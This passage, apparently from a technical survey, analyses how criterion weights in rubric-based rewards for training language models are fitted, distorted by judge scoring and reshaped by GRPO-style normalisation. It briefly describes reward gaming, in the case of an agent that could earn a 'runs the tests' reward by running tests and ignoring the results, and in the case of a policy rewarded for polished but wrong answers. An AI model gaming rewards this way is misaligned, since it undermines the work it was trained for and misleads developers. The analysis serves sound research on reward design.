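| Equal | 85.5 | 77.7 |
| Gating network | 86.0 | not tested |
| ENCORE | 88.5 | 83.1 |

ENCORE did best with both models, but the size of its advantage is uncertain. With Llama 3.1, almost all of the gain over equal weights came from one of the five tasks, where accuracy rose from 79.4% to 91.9%, while accuracy on the other four changed by 2 points or less. With Llama 3, random weights beat equal weights by 2.9 points, and a single random rule did slightly better than all ten weighted equally. Equal weighting was therefore an unusually weak baseline for Llama 3, and random weights are a fairer one.

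The gating network improved on equal weights by only half a point. Prompt-specific weights probably help less when all ten rules concern safety than when the attributes range from safety to correctness, as in ArmoRM.

### Fitting weights to outcomes

In some fields, the label can be a result instead of someone's opinion. In *Before the Rollout Ends*, Yao, Zeng and colleagues (2026) trained an agent to fix software bugs, where automated tests show whether the fix works. They wanted to reward the agent after 40 steps, before it finished. For each task, a stronger model, GPT-5.6 Sol, compared earlier successful and unsuccessful attempts and wrote a weighted rubric, with criteria such as whether the agent had found the relevant code.

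Yao and colleagues found that the model usually picked useful criteria but often gave too much weight to secondary behaviour and too little to the main reason attempts failed. They kept the criteria and searched for the weights that made successful attempts outscore failed ones most often on each task. The search changed one weight at a time. Each weight could be 0 or from 0.5 to 5, and at most six criteria could have a nonzero weight.

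To keep the result from depending on tiny differences in score, they tested each set of weights on 200 altered copies of the judge's scores. In each copy, every score on the five-point scale had a 10% chance of moving down a point and a 10% chance of moving up one.

The new weights raised the share of correctly ordered pairs from 66.4% to 72.9% on 3,410 pairs not used in the search. This is a large gain for a change in weights alone, but it probably overstates how well the weights work on new attempts. Yao and colleagues split the data at random by pair rather than by attempt, so the same attempts appear in both sets. For example, suppose attempts A and C passed the tests while B and D failed. If the search used the pairs A–B, C–B and A–D, it already had the scores and results of both attempts in the "new" pair C–D.

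Each task also had few labels. If the 13,639 training pairs came from all 500 tasks in the benchmark, each task had about 27 pairs, many of which shared an attempt. The rubrics averaged nearly four criteria per task, and Dawes's rule would require at least 57 independent observations for that many.

When the agent trained on these rubrics, the judge's scores agreed with the test results on 60.9% of pairs, down from 72.9%. Part of this drop is to be expected, because the agent's behaviour changed during training. Yao and colleagues did not report what the agreement would have been with the original weights, so it's not clear how much of the gain remained.

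### When criteria rise and fall together

Fitted weights are unreliable when the criteria are strongly correlated. If correct responses are nearly always well written, the labels cannot show which quality people were rewarding. Weights of 2 on accuracy and 0 on style then predict almost the same choices as weights of 1 and 1.

If the score differences on two criteria correlate at ρ, a linear regression needs 1/(1 − ρ²) times as many labels to estimate each weight as precisely as it would if they were uncorrelated. That is about 1.3 times as many at ρ = 0.5, 5 times at 0.9 and 10 times at 0.95.

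The results of Feuer and colleagues are an extreme case. If style correlates with the overall score at 0.999 and completeness at 0.963, then the two must correlate with each other at 0.95 or more. The correlations alone therefore can't establish that style drives the verdict. The experiment with sarcastic and incorrect responses is better evidence because it breaks the usual connection between the qualities.

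A poorly determined weight does little harm while the criteria stay correlated, but training the policy can break that correlation. If the policy learns to write polished but wrong answers, a style weight of 1 will reward them but a weight of 0 will not, even though both fit the original labels almost equally well. Labelling pairs made to differ on a single criterion, or to set one criterion against another, determines the weights much more efficiently than collecting more labels of the same kind.

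### Biases and disagreements in the labels

Weights fitted to preference labels reflect the labellers' mistakes as well as their values. Hosking and colleagues told language models to write in an assertive or a cautious tone and found that crowdworkers missed more factual errors in the assertive texts. Assertiveness also had a correlation of 0.68 with overall quality ratings. The direction of causation is unclear, but a regression that includes assertiveness as a criterion would probably give it a positive weight. Leaving it out doesn't remove the bias, because the regression then attributes some of its effect to criteria that assertive texts appear to meet, such as factual correctness.

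The separate criterion ratings can be biased as well. To check that people were paying attention, Hosking and colleagues showed them some responses that belonged to a different prompt. People rightly rated these lower for relevance, but they also reported more factual errors and self-contradictions, which don't depend on the prompt. A poor overall impression seems to have affected the separate ratings, which makes a regression of overall ratings on criterion ratings harder to interpret.

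Other biases come from what labellers know. In one of Mu and colleagues' experiments, some labellers preferred responses about self-harm that gave the number of a US suicide hotline, which doesn't help users in other countries. Weights fitted to those labels would reward giving that number to users in any country.

Labellers can also disagree for good reasons. Suppose 60% of them like brevity, with a weight of 1.5, and 40% dislike it, with a weight of −1.5. If two responses differ only in brevity, the shorter one wins 56% of the time, and the fitted weight is 0.26, a mild preference for short responses that none of the labellers has. A gating network like ArmoRM's would not separate the two groups, because its input is the prompt and includes no information about the person.

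### Weights that predict and weights that should govern

Weights fitted to preference labels can be wrong for training even when the labels are accurate and the labelers agree. Fitting finds the weights that best predict people's choices, and a criterion can be a poor predictor for reasons unrelated to its importance. For example, if nearly all the responses in a dataset recommend a safe drug dose, dose safety determines the preferred response in very few pairs. The data then provide little information about that criterion's weight, and a penalty like the Lasso's may set it to zero, even though a developer would want a dangerous dose to lower a response's reward sharply.

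Unreliable scoring lowers weights in a similar way. If half of all responses meet a criterion and the judge misjudges 20% of responses at random, a linear regression shrinks the criterion's weight to 60% of its true value, provided that the other criteria are unrelated. The smaller weight is right for predicting labels, but in training it reduces the penalty for violations simply because they are hard to detect. ENCORE deliberately gives less weight to rules whose ratings are scattered, even when a rule guards against a serious harm. A better judge or a clearer criterion would reduce the noise without lowering the rule's priority.

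Fitting weights to outcomes has a related problem. Agents that check their work may succeed more often, so a criterion like "runs the tests after editing" could get a large weight because it predicts success. Once the agent is rewarded for meeting that criterion, it can earn the reward by running the tests and ignoring the results.

Mu and colleagues avoided part of the problem by first deciding which responses should rank higher and then fitting weights to produce that order. The weights don't estimate what anyone values, and many of the features overlap so much that the individual weights would be hard to interpret even if they did. They could still check the ranking, and before training the policy they tested whether the total reward put responses left out of the fit in the intended order.

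## How the judge's scoring changes a weight

Each weight multiplies a score from the judge, so a criterion's effect on the ranking depends on how much its scores vary as well as on its weight. If nearly all responses get the same score on a criterion, even a large weight has little effect on the ranking.

### Nominal and effective weights

Researchers in educational testing met this problem when they combined marks on several questions or tests. The number in the formula is the nominal weight, which is the same thing as an assigned weight. Paruolo, Saisana and Saltelli (2011), in *Ratings and rankings*, credit Stanley and Wang, writing in 1968 and 1970, with a formula for the effective weight:

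effective weight of criterion k = cov(w_k s_k, R) / var(R)

This is criterion k's share of the variance of the total. The shares add up to 1, although a share can be negative.

In an example from Paruolo and colleagues, a dean gives equal weight to professors' publications, teaching and administrative work. The three scores are uncorrelated, but publication scores have seven times the variance of each of the others. Publications therefore have an effective weight of 7/9, and the other two have 1/9 each. (The paper gives 1/63 for each of the other two, but the shares have to add up to 1 when the scores are uncorrelated.) Standardising the scores first would make the effective weights equal. Brown reports that Wang and Stanley also found that unequal weights are rarely worth the trouble in practice, especially for single test items.

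Correlations between scores, which arise when criteria in a rubric overlap, have a similar effect. The 2009 Human Development Index gave life expectancy a weight of 1/3 and school enrolment a weight of 1/9. But its four indicators rise and fall together across countries, and Paruolo and colleagues found that all four had about the same influence on the index. They also found that for four of the five indices they checked, no set of positive weights would give each indicator its stated importance.

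The nominal weights still determined how much a country gained from a rise in each score. A country gained three times as much from a rise of 0.1 in its life expectancy score as from the same rise in its enrolment score. The effective weights instead describe which indicators account for the differences between countries.

The same distinction applies to a rubric. Suppose half of all responses meet one yes/no criterion and 95% meet another, and the two are equally weighted and uncorrelated. The first contributes 84% of the variance in the total score and the second 16%, but a response loses the same number of points for failing either one. The judge's scoring, however, can change how much one criterion counts relative to the other.

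### The reward gain

Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking*, studied judges that return a continuous score. They asked the judge whether a response meets a criterion, and the score was the log probability of "Yes" minus the log probability of "No". A score of 0 means the judge gives both answers equal probability, 2 means it gives "Yes" a probability of 88%, and 6 means 99.8%.

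A criterion's reward gain, Δ_k, is the judge's average score for responses that meet the criterion minus its average score for those that don't. Each score can then be written as

s_k = a_k + Δ_k y_k + ε_k

where y_k is 1 if the response really meets the criterion and 0 if not, a_k is the average score when it doesn't, and ε_k is whatever remains. Meeting the criterion adds w_kΔ_k to the weighted sum on average, so the weight that acts is the assigned weight times the gain.

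A hypothetical rubric for medical answers gives equal weight to two criteria, whether the answer has a heading and whether its diagnosis is correct. The judge can easily detect a heading, so it scores an answer 6 with one and −6 without. It is less confident about the diagnosis, so it scores a correct one 2 and a wrong one −2. The gain is 12 for the heading and 4 for the diagnosis, so the equal weights act as 3 to 1 in favour of the heading. An answer with a heading and a wrong diagnosis averages 2, while one with a correct diagnosis and no heading averages −2. Doubling the weight on the diagnosis still leaves the first answer ahead, and tripling it produces a tie.

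The gains depend on the format of the scores. If the developer uses the probability of "Yes" instead of the log difference, the gains in this example become 0.995 and 0.76, and their ratio falls from 3 to about 1.3.

Yes/no verdicts can have unequal gains too, because judges make mistakes. The gain is then the share of satisfactory responses the judge passes minus the share of unsatisfactory ones it passes. If the judge passes 95% of satisfactory responses and 5% of unsatisfactory ones on one criterion, but 70% and 40% on another, the gains are 0.90 and 0.30, again a ratio of 3 to 1.

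To measure gains, Fan and colleagues needed to know which criteria each response actually met. They used PointRubric, a dataset from *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Xie, Zhao and colleagues, 2026). Each of its 1,042 questions has four responses and six criteria, two "hard" (mandatory) and four "soft" (about quality). GPT-4o labelled whether each response met each criterion. In a check of 100 responses, a person agreed with 90.9% of its labels, counting each hard criterion three times.

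With Mistral-7B as the judge, the gains had a mean of 22.0 and a standard deviation of 9.3. With yes/no verdicts, the mean was 0.71 and the standard deviation 0.37, a larger spread relative to the mean. Some of this spread is probably due to chance, because Fan and colleagues define the gain within each group of responses, and a PointRubric group has only four responses.

A new judge can therefore change the effective weights even if the rubric stays the same. Reading the same model's verdicts in a different way could also change them. Xie and colleagues tested three ways of reading verdicts from the small model Qwen3-1.7B. Its written verdicts agreed with 52% of the labels. Comparing its probabilities for "Yes" and "No" raised agreement to 77%, and a simple classifier trained on the model's internal state reached 88%.

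### Three parts of a reward difference

Fan and colleagues assume equal weights and call response i better than response j if it meets more criteria. They then split the difference in reward between the two into three parts:

R_i − R_j = B + G + E

B, the base signal, is what the difference would be if every criterion had the average gain. It equals the average gain times how many more criteria i meets than j, divided by K. G, the imbalance term, is calculated from the amount by which each criterion's gain exceeds the average. These amounts are added for criteria that only i meets and subtracted for criteria that only j meets, and the total is divided by K. E is the average difference between the two responses' residuals.

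Suppose the medical rubric also has a criterion for advice on when to see a doctor, which the judge scores 1 if met and −1 if not. The three gains are 12, 4 and 2, with an average of 6. Answer A has the correct diagnosis and the advice, while answer B has only the heading. A meets one more criterion, so B = 6 × 1/3 = 2. The imbalance term is

G = [(4 − 6) + (2 − 6) − (12 − 6)] / 3 = −4

The total is −2, so the worse answer wins even though the judge made no mistakes and the residuals are zero.

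The imbalance can also help the better answer. If the better answer had the heading and the advice and the worse one had only the diagnosis, G would be +1.33 and the lead would grow from 2 to 3.33.

With Mistral-7B on PointRubric, the original scores ordered 99.0% of pairs correctly when G was positive and 86.4% when it was negative. Some difference is inevitable, since a negative G always narrows the better response's lead. But the size of the difference depends on the judge, and it was smaller with the larger Qwen3.6-27B, at 98.1% and 94.3%.

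### Why equal gains did not help

The obvious remedy is to subtract a_k from each score and divide the result by Δ_k, which gives every criterion a gain of 1 and removes G. This correction requires the true labels, which a developer wouldn't have during training, but Fan and colleagues used them to test how much it could achieve.

It made the rankings worse. The main measure is the percentage of questions for which the rewards rank every pair of responses correctly, ignoring pairs that meet the same number of criteria. The table also includes RubricHub-6, a set of 565 prompts with 16 criteria and six responses each.

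| Judge and data | Log scores, before | Log scores, after | Yes/no, before | Yes/no, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, PointRubric | 75.30 | 70.26 | 31.41 | 30.70 |
| Mistral-7B, RubricHub-6 | 14.87 | 12.39 | 2.30 | 3.01 |
| Qwen3.6-27B, PointRubric | 84.89 | 79.14 | 62.83 | 62.11 |
| Qwen3.6-27B, RubricHub-6 | 36.99 | 21.95 | 17.17 | 17.88 |

Fan and colleagues explain that dividing by a criterion's gain also divides the residual, so a criterion with a small gain becomes very noisy.

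Suppose a rubric has only two criteria, the heading (gain 12) and the advice (gain 2), and each score has random noise with a standard deviation of 2. The original scores misrank about 0.1% of pairs that differ only in the heading and 31% of pairs that differ only in the advice. After the correction, noise in the advice scores affects both comparisons equally, and 24% of each kind are misranked. If the two kinds of pair are equally common, the correction raises the overall error rate from 15% to 24%.

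In this example, the judge's scores for good and bad responses differ most on the criteria it judges most reliably, so the unequal gains roughly weight the criteria by reliability. This improves the ranking if all the criteria matter equally. It is less desirable if the most important criterion is hard to judge, because that criterion then counts for less.

Part of the drop may also come from how the experiment handled criteria that all the responses to a question met, or that none did. These criteria had no gain to divide by, so Fan and colleagues left their original scores in place. Such a criterion can't affect the true order, but its scores still vary from response to response. Gains on the log scale average about 22 points, so even modest variation in these scores can outweigh the other criteria once their gains have been reduced to 1.

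This affected at least one criterion in 114 of the 417 PointRubric questions and 444 of the 565 RubricHub-6 prompts. The correction changed accuracy by less than a point for yes/no scores, which were already on a scale from 0 to 1. Both explanations fit these results. Repeating the test only on questions where every criterion separates the responses would help distinguish between the two explanations.

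### Clipping extreme scores

Fan and colleagues' own remedy, Dual-Center Clipping (DCC), leaves the gains unequal but limits how far apart two scores can be. For each prompt, it sorts the scores of all responses on all criteria and splits them into a low and a high cluster, choosing the split that minimizes the total absolute distance between the scores and their cluster's median. DCC then raises any score below the lower median to that median, lowers any score above the upper median to that median, and takes the usual weighted average.

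For the two medical answers, the six scores are −6, −2, −1, 1, 2 and 6. The best split is between −1 and 1, and the medians of the two halves are −2 and 2.

| Criterion | A, original | B, original | A, clipped | B, clipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heading | −6 | 6 | −2 | 2 |
| Correct diagnosis | 2 | −2 | 2 | −2 |
| Advice on seeing a doctor | 1 | −1 | 1 | −1 |
| Average | −1 | 1 | 0.33 | −0.33 |

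The better answer now wins. Clipping has reduced the heading's gain from 12 to 4, so the heading counts as much as the diagnosis instead of three times as much. The advice, with a gain of 2, still counts half as much as either, because its scores already lie within the limits and clipping doesn't change them.

DCC produced an entirely correct ranking for more questions than the original scores did, with both judges and on both datasets. On PointRubric, accuracy rose from 75.3% to 77.2% with Mistral-7B (eight questions) and from 84.9% to 85.4% with Qwen3.6-27B (two questions). On RubricHub-6, it rose from 14.9% to 16.1% with Mistral-7B and from 37.0% to 42.1% with Qwen3.6-27B. Replacing Mistral-7B with Qwen3.6-27B raised accuracy much more than clipping did.

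Most of DCC's benefit comes from the upper limit. The original scores were correct for 961 of the 1,964 combinations of judge and question, compared with 1,004 when clipping only from above and 1,007 with DCC.

Fan and colleagues also used the clipped scores as a GRPO reward. They trained Mistral-7B on writing prompts with 31 or 32 criteria each, using Qwen3.6-27B as the judge, and repeated each run with three random seeds. They tested the trained models on WritingBench, where a separate model scores each text from 10 to 100. The untrained model scored 43.3. Training on the original scores raised this to 45.8, on the probability of "Yes" to 48.5, and on the clipped scores to 52.2. The standard deviation between seeds was at most 0.42 points, so the differences are unlikely to be due to chance.

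Better ranking may not be the only reason for the improvement. With Qwen3.6-27B as the judge, probabilities ranked responses about as well as the original scores did, yet the model trained with them scored 2.7 points higher. Both clipping and probabilities limit extreme scores, which also affects the size of the advantages in GRPO.

### Equal, official and learned weights

PointRubric's official weights are 3 for each hard criterion and 1 for each soft one. Fan and colleagues compared these with equal weights and with weights from a small neural network, on 521 questions that they had not used to train the network.

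In their other ranking tests, the true order comes from counting the criteria each response meets, which favours equal weighting. This comparison uses the official weighted total instead, which favours the official weights. The table gives the percentage of questions whose responses are ranked entirely correctly under equal weights, and the change in percentage points when official or learned weights replace them. The RLVR² method keeps only the order of the responses on each criterion.

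| Scores | Mistral-7B, equal | Change with official | Change with learned | Qwen3.6-27B, equal | Change with official | Change with learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 75.8 | 0 | +0.4 | 81.6 | −0.8 | −0.2 |
| Yes/no | 30.7 | +1.3 | +2.1 | 56.8 | +1.7 | +5.2 |
| Probability | 74.5 | 0 | +0.6 | 81.4 | −1.0 | +0.6 |
| RLVR² | 70.6 | −0.4 | +1.5 | 78.7 | +0.4 | +0.4 |
| DCC | 80.2 | −0.4 | +1.4 | 81.0 | +0.4 | +1.9 |

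The official weights gave lower accuracy than equal weights in four of the ten settings, higher accuracy in four and the same accuracy in two. The largest loss was five questions and the largest gain was nine, with each question worth 0.19 points. It is surprising that the official weights did not help more, since they also defined the right answer.

Different gains may explain this. In Xie and colleagues' check of the labels, the person and GPT-4o agreed more often on hard criteria than on soft ones, which suggests that hard criteria are easier to judge. If hard criteria had twice the gain of soft ones, equal weights would act as 2 to 1 and the official weights as 6 to 1, so equal weights would be closer to the intended ratio of 3 to 1.

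Weights can also change little in PointRubric because every question has one response that meets all six criteria, which comes first under any positive weights, and one that scores no more than 3 out of 10. The official weights helped most with yes/no verdicts, where they break ties that this measure would otherwise count as errors.

The learned weights beat equal weights in nine of the ten settings and lost by one question in the tenth. The network has 609 parameters and takes as input the judge's scores for all four responses and which criteria are hard. Fan and colleagues trained it to reproduce the official order on 417 other questions, with the same kind of loss Mu and colleagues used for their safety rules. It could therefore learn to adjust for how the judge scores, unlike fixed weights of 3 and 1. Its largest improvement over equal weights was 5.2 points, for yes/no verdicts from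 Qwen3.6-27B. With the other kinds of score, it never gained more than 2 points.

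## How the training algorithm changes a weight

GRPO turns rewards into advantages by subtracting the group's mean and dividing by its standard deviation, and both steps affect how much a criterion counts. Subtracting the mean removes any reward the responses share, so a criterion that all of them pass or all of them fail has no influence on the update, whatever its weight.

Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *CompoWorld*, derived what each criterion contributes. The advantage of response i is

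A_i = [w₁(s_i1 − m₁) + … + w_K(s_iK − m_K)] / (W σ_R)

Here s_ik is the response's score on criterion k, m_k is the group's average score on that criterion, W is the total weight and σ_R is the standard deviation of the rewards. W and σ_R are the same for every criterion, so criteria differ only in the term w_k(s_ik − m_k). The typical size of this term across the group is the criterion's pull on the update. It equals w_kσ_k, the criterion's weight times the standard deviation of its scores.

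For a yes/no criterion with pass rate p, the spread is √(p(1 − p)), which is 0.50 at a pass rate of 50% and 0.14 at 98%. A criterion's pull is its weight times its spread, so a criterion with weight 1 that half of responses pass has a larger pull (0.50) than a criterion with weight 3 that 98% pass (0.42).

The gap can be wider in the update itself, which also depends on how easily the policy can change its behaviour. In the simplest model, a separate parameter of the policy sets the log-odds of meeting each criterion. The expected change to each parameter is then proportional to w_k p(1 − p), which is 0.06 for the major criterion and 0.25 for the minor one.

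A response that fails the major criterion still loses three points, but few responses fail it. With a 98% pass rate, 72% of groups of 16 contain no failure, and the criterion has no pull in those groups, so it affects training only intermittently. When exactly one response fails, the pull is 0.73.

Dividing by the standard deviation enlarges whatever differences remain. If all 16 responses in a group name the correct capital and differ only in whether they end with a friendly closing, the closing alone determines the update. The advantages would be the same if the closing had ten times the weight. A criterion's weight therefore affects the update only when other criteria also vary within the group.

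Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, found that between 52% and 81% of criteria, depending on the setting, got the same verdict for every response in a group. The set of criteria whose verdicts vary also changes as the policy improves, so effective weights shift during training even if the assigned weights stay fixed.

### Normalising each reward separately

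Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, modified GRPO so that each reward's pull matches its assigned weight. For each reward separately, the algorithm subtracts the group's mean and divides by the group's standard deviation. It multiplies the results by their weights and adds them up. It then rescales the totals over the whole batch so that advantages don't grow with the number of rewards. Xia and colleagues' normalisation of rubric dimensions follows the same principle.

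After this step, any reward that varies within the group has a spread of 1. If at least one response fails the criterion with weight 3, that criterion has three times as much influence as the one with weight 1.

Liu and colleagues argue for GDPO on the grounds that GRPO discards information. With only two responses, GRPO's advantages don't depend on the size of the gap between them. Under GDPO with two yes/no rewards, the advantages grow with the gap, from ±0.71 if the better response leads on one reward to ±1.41 if it leads on both.

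GRPO also can't distinguish between responses with equal totals. Ye, Saveris and colleagues (2026) prove in *BalCapRL* that a response's GRPO advantage depends only on its total when the other responses are held fixed. Liu and colleagues illustrate the problem with three responses. Two earn only the first reward, and the third earns only the second. All three totals are 1, so GRPO gives every response an advantage of zero.

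They write that GDPO would give nonzero advantages here, but with equal weights the advantages are zero. The two rewards have the same spread, so the normalised scores cancel (0.58 − 0.58 for the first two responses and −1.15 + 1.15 for the third). The example needs rewards with different spreads. Suppose there are four responses and three criteria, the first two responses meet the same criterion, and the other two each meet a different one. GDPO then gives the first two a slightly negative advantage and the other two a slightly positive one, because they met rarer criteria. It's debatable whether this is an improvement, since someone who gives three criteria equal weights has said that meeting any one of them is worth the same.

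GDPO also amplifies rare failures. If a fraction p of the responses in a group pass a yes/no criterion, each failure gets a normalised score of −√(p/(1 − p)) and each pass gets √((1 − p)/p). In a group of 16 where 8 pass, each failure gets −1 and each pass gets +1. If 15 pass, the single failure gets −3.87 and each pass gets +0.26.

Standardizing each criterion across the answers before weighting it can reverse the intended priorities. Suppose accuracy has weight 2 and having a heading has weight 1. Half of the 16 answers are correct, and only one answer, a correct one, lacks a heading. That answer scores 2 × 1 − 3.87 = −1.87, while a wrong answer with a heading scores 2 × (−1) + 0.26 = −1.74 and ranks above it. With the plain weighted sum, the correct answer would score 2 and the wrong one 1.

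The amplification is useful if the one failure is a dangerous drug dose, but harmful if the failure is trivial or the judge made a mistake. Mistakes make up a larger share of recorded failures when nearly all responses pass. The same formula gives +3.87 to the only response that meets a criterion, which helps the policy learn from a rare success but also amplifies the error if the judge wrongly passed that response.

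### What GDPO achieved

Liu and colleagues first trained small models to call software tools, with one reward for correctness and one for format. Averaged over five runs, a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained with GDPO had higher accuracy than one trained with GRPO (32.8% versus 30.2%) and formatted more of its outputs correctly (80.7% versus 76.3%). With a 3-billion-parameter model, GDPO scored 1.7 points higher on accuracy and 0.6 points higher on format.

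These gains may come partly from rescaling. The correctness reward ran from −3 to 3 and the format reward from 0 to 1, so the plain sum did not weight them equally. A GRPO run with a larger weight on format would show how much of the gains rescaling explains. Keeping GRPO's sum but dropping the division by the standard deviation did not help, and the model trained that way never learned the format.

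In the mathematics experiments, models received one reward for a correct answer and another for staying within 4,000 tokens, each scored 0 or 1. GDPO produced fewer overlong answers than GRPO in all 15 combinations of three models and five benchmarks. It was more accurate in ten, tied in one and less accurate in four. Its largest advantage in accuracy was for DeepSeek-R1-1.5B on AIME, a set of competition problems, where the model scored 29.4% with GDPO and 23.1% with GRPO. The model scored 29.8% before training, so GDPO mostly avoided a loss. All three models were less accurate on AIME after training with either method, but their answers were much shorter.

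Normalising the rewards did not make the weights easy to use. Liu and colleagues trained DeepSeek-R1-7B with the weight on length reduced from 1 to 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25. At 0.75 and 0.5, the share of overlong answers on AIME changed by at most 1.3 points with either algorithm, and only a weight of 0.25 clearly raised it. They attribute this to a difference in difficulty, since a model can learn to stop early much faster than it can learn to solve harder problems. Both algorithms had nearly maximised the length reward of the 1.5-billion-parameter model within about 100 steps.

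The case for separate normalisation is strongest when rewards have very different scales. Joarder, Sikdar and colleagues (*Two is better than one*, 2026) trained models without correct answers by rewarding agreement among the sampled answers and the model's confidence in its own words. When they added the two rewards before normalising, confidence dominated the gradient by roughly a factor of ten, and accuracy was lower than with separate normalisation. Ye and colleagues also report better results with separate normalisation than with GRPO when training image captioning on graded rewards for correctness, coverage and language. These experiments used only a few rewards, the same ones for every prompt. With a rubric of 20 yes/no criteria, GDPO would amplify many more rare failures.

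### Weighting criteria by disagreement

GDPO keeps the assigned weights but changes their effect. Other methods recalculate the weights during training, and Yazdani and colleagues describe two of them. POW3R, by Tyagi and colleagues, rescales human-assigned weights according to how much the responses to a prompt differ on each criterion. DIVA, by Cook and colleagues, weights each criterion by the variance of its scores across responses.

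These methods favour criteria on which responses differ, on the grounds that the policy can learn only from those. GRPO already favours such criteria, so the methods strengthen a tendency that GDPO cancels. With yes/no scores, weighting by variance makes a criterion's pull proportional to the cube of its spread. A criterion that half the responses pass then pulls 4.6 times as hard as one that 90% pass, compared with 1.7 times under equal fixed weights.

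Variance also can't distinguish real differences from noise. If the judge guesses at random on a criterion, about half of the responses pass and the variance is at its maximum.

Yazdani and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-4B with POW3R, DIVA and fixed points on four sets of medical, scientific and general prompts. They measured the weighted share of available points that the trained policy earned. Fixed points reached 73.8%, POW3R 74.7% and DIVA 73.1%. Each figure comes from a single training run, so POW3R's gain of 0.9 percentage points and DIVA's loss of 0.7 may both be due to chance.

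### Weighting criteria by what is still unmet

Criteria that 10% and 90% of responses pass have the same spread, but only the first leaves much to learn. *CompoWorld*'s weighting distinguishes between them. It gives each criterion the weight

w_k = λ + (1 − p_k)

where p_k is the pass rate in the current group and λ is a small constant, set to 0.01. With groups of eight responses, a criterion that only one response meets gets a weight of 0.885, and a criterion that seven meet gets 0.135. The pull is strongest at a pass rate of about 25%. A criterion that all eight fail gets the largest weight of all, but it still has no effect.

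*CompoWorld* trains agents on office tasks that involve several online services, such as moving a calendar event and notifying the invitees. A task succeeds only if the agent meets every criterion, so partial credit can be misleading. On AutomationBench, a test of business workflows, the final model averaged 73% partial credit but completed 32% of tasks.

On a held-out set, the run with reweighting started lower than the run without it (about 0.63 against 0.68), overtook it around step 50, and led by 0.76 to 0.67 at step 140. Part of that lead came from a decline in the run without reweighting, from 0.70 around step 110. If both runs started from the same model, the initial gap also suggests that the scores are noisy or not fully comparable. The whole reinforcement learning stage added an average of only 1.2 points across eight benchmarks.

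Focal Reward, the method of Huang and colleagues, starts from base weights, which can be equal or set by a language model. It multiplies each base weight by

(1 − P_k + ε)^γ

where P_k is how fully the responses meet criterion k, on a scale from 0 to 1, ε is a small constant and γ is 2. It then rescales the weights to keep their total constant. The average that defines P_k counts high-reward responses more heavily, so a criterion counts as nearly met once the best responses meet it.

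Squaring has a strong effect. Suppose accuracy has a base weight of 3 and is 90% met, while tone has a base weight of 1 and is 40% met. Ignoring ε, accuracy's new weight is 3 × 0.1² = 0.03 and tone's is 1 × 0.6² = 0.36, so accuracy falls from three times tone's weight to a twelfth of it.

The better version of Focal Reward beat the better of two sets of fixed weights (equal or from GPT-4o) by an average of 2.2 points across six benchmarks for Qwen2.5-7B, 1.4 for Qwen3-8B and 2.5 for Qwen3-30B-A3B. More than half of the 2.5-point gain came from one chat benchmark, Arena-Hard, where the score rose from 80.2 to 88.7. Models trained with Focal Reward also wrote shorter answers than those trained with fixed weights, so longer answers don't explain the gains.

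### Adjusting weights within limits

*MetaRubric* (Fan and Yoon, 2026) also gives more weight to criteria the policy fails, but limits how far the weights can move. It sorts medical criteria into four severity classes, in order of increasing base weight: "nice-to-have", "should-have", "must-have" and "contraindication". It estimates one adjustment for each group of criteria, because failures on a single criterion are too sparse to estimate one from. It groups criteria by severity class and by whether and how they change when one fact in the prompt changes, such as the patient's age.

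At the end of each training stage, a separate grading pass measures how often the policy fails the criteria in each group. Groups that fail more often than average gain weight and the others lose it:

τ_g ← τ_g + η(L_g − L̄), weight = base weight × exp(τ_g)

Here L_g is the group's failure rate, L̄ is the average over groups and η is the step size. The adjustments must average zero, and none may exceed the smallest gap between neighbouring classes. If the base weights were 1, 2, 4 and 8, no weight could more than double or fall by more than half. Another rule preserves the order of the classes among criteria that respond to the changed fact in the same way. Between criteria that respond differently, neighbouring classes can still change order, but the weight of a nice-to-have can at most equal that of a must-have.

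The full method beat GRPO with a static judge by 6.0 to 20.4 points on PubMedQA, a test of questions about medical abstracts, and by 2.5 to 3.2 points on HealthBench-Hard. The adjusted weights account for only part of this gain, because the method also rewrites unclear criteria, checks that responses contain the evidence for each one and adds a second reward. Freezing both the weights and the wording lowered Qwen3-4B's HealthBench-Hard score by 3.2 points, and freezing either one alone lowered it less. The wording mattered more than the weights on HealthBench-Hard, but less on a test of dental X-rays. Fan and Yoon ran each configuration once.

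### A statistical model of the criteria

Yazdani and colleagues replace the weighted sum altogether. Their method, Rubric Response Theory (RRT), borrows from the statistics of school testing, where a model estimates a pupil's ability from the pattern of right and wrong answers. It assumes that each response has a single underlying quality z and passes criterion k with probability

Φ(a_k(z − b_k))

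where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The difficulty b_k is the quality at which a response has a 50% chance of passing. The discrimination a_k is how sharply that chance rises with quality. A small network predicts both numbers from the text of the prompt and the criterion, and new verdicts update it during training. The reward is the most probable value of z given all the verdicts and a normal prior.

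Under this model, surprising verdicts affect the reward more. Suppose two criteria have discrimination 1 and the prior is standard normal. If their difficulties are −1 and 0, a response that passes only the easier one gets a reward of −0.25, and one that passes only the harder one gets −0.30, because failing an easy criterion is more informative. If the difficulties are 0 and 1, the rewards are +0.25 and +0.30, because passing a hard criterion is now more informative. A weighted sum with equal weights would give the two responses the same reward in both cases.

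With Qwen3.5-4B, RRT earned 75.5% of the available points, 1.7 percentage points more than training on those points directly. It had no similar advantage on other models. The share of criteria met was 0.2 percentage points lower with RRT than with fixed points on Qwen3.5-2B, and 0.1 higher on Llama 3.1 8B. Each result again comes from one run.

The model of difficulty can also be used to choose which criteria to judge. When RRT used only the half of the criteria predicted to be most informative, Qwen3.5-4B scored within 0.1 points of what it scored when trained on fixed points with every criterion judged. Judging was the slowest part of training, so judging fewer criteria cut the time per step by about a quarter on the medical and science data.

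RRT depends on the assumption that all the criteria reflect one shared quality. This is reasonable for a list of facts in a medical answer, but not for brevity and completeness, because improving one can make the other harder to achieve.

### One class of criteria at a time

A developer can also avoid setting weights between classes of criteria by training on one class at a time. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning with Contextual Rubric Rewards* (Lan, 2026) sorts HealthBench criteria into accuracy, completeness, instruction following, context awareness and communication quality. Each stage of training uses the weighted average for one class and ignores the rest. The points physicians gave each criterion still set the balance within a class, but the training schedule replaces the weights between classes.

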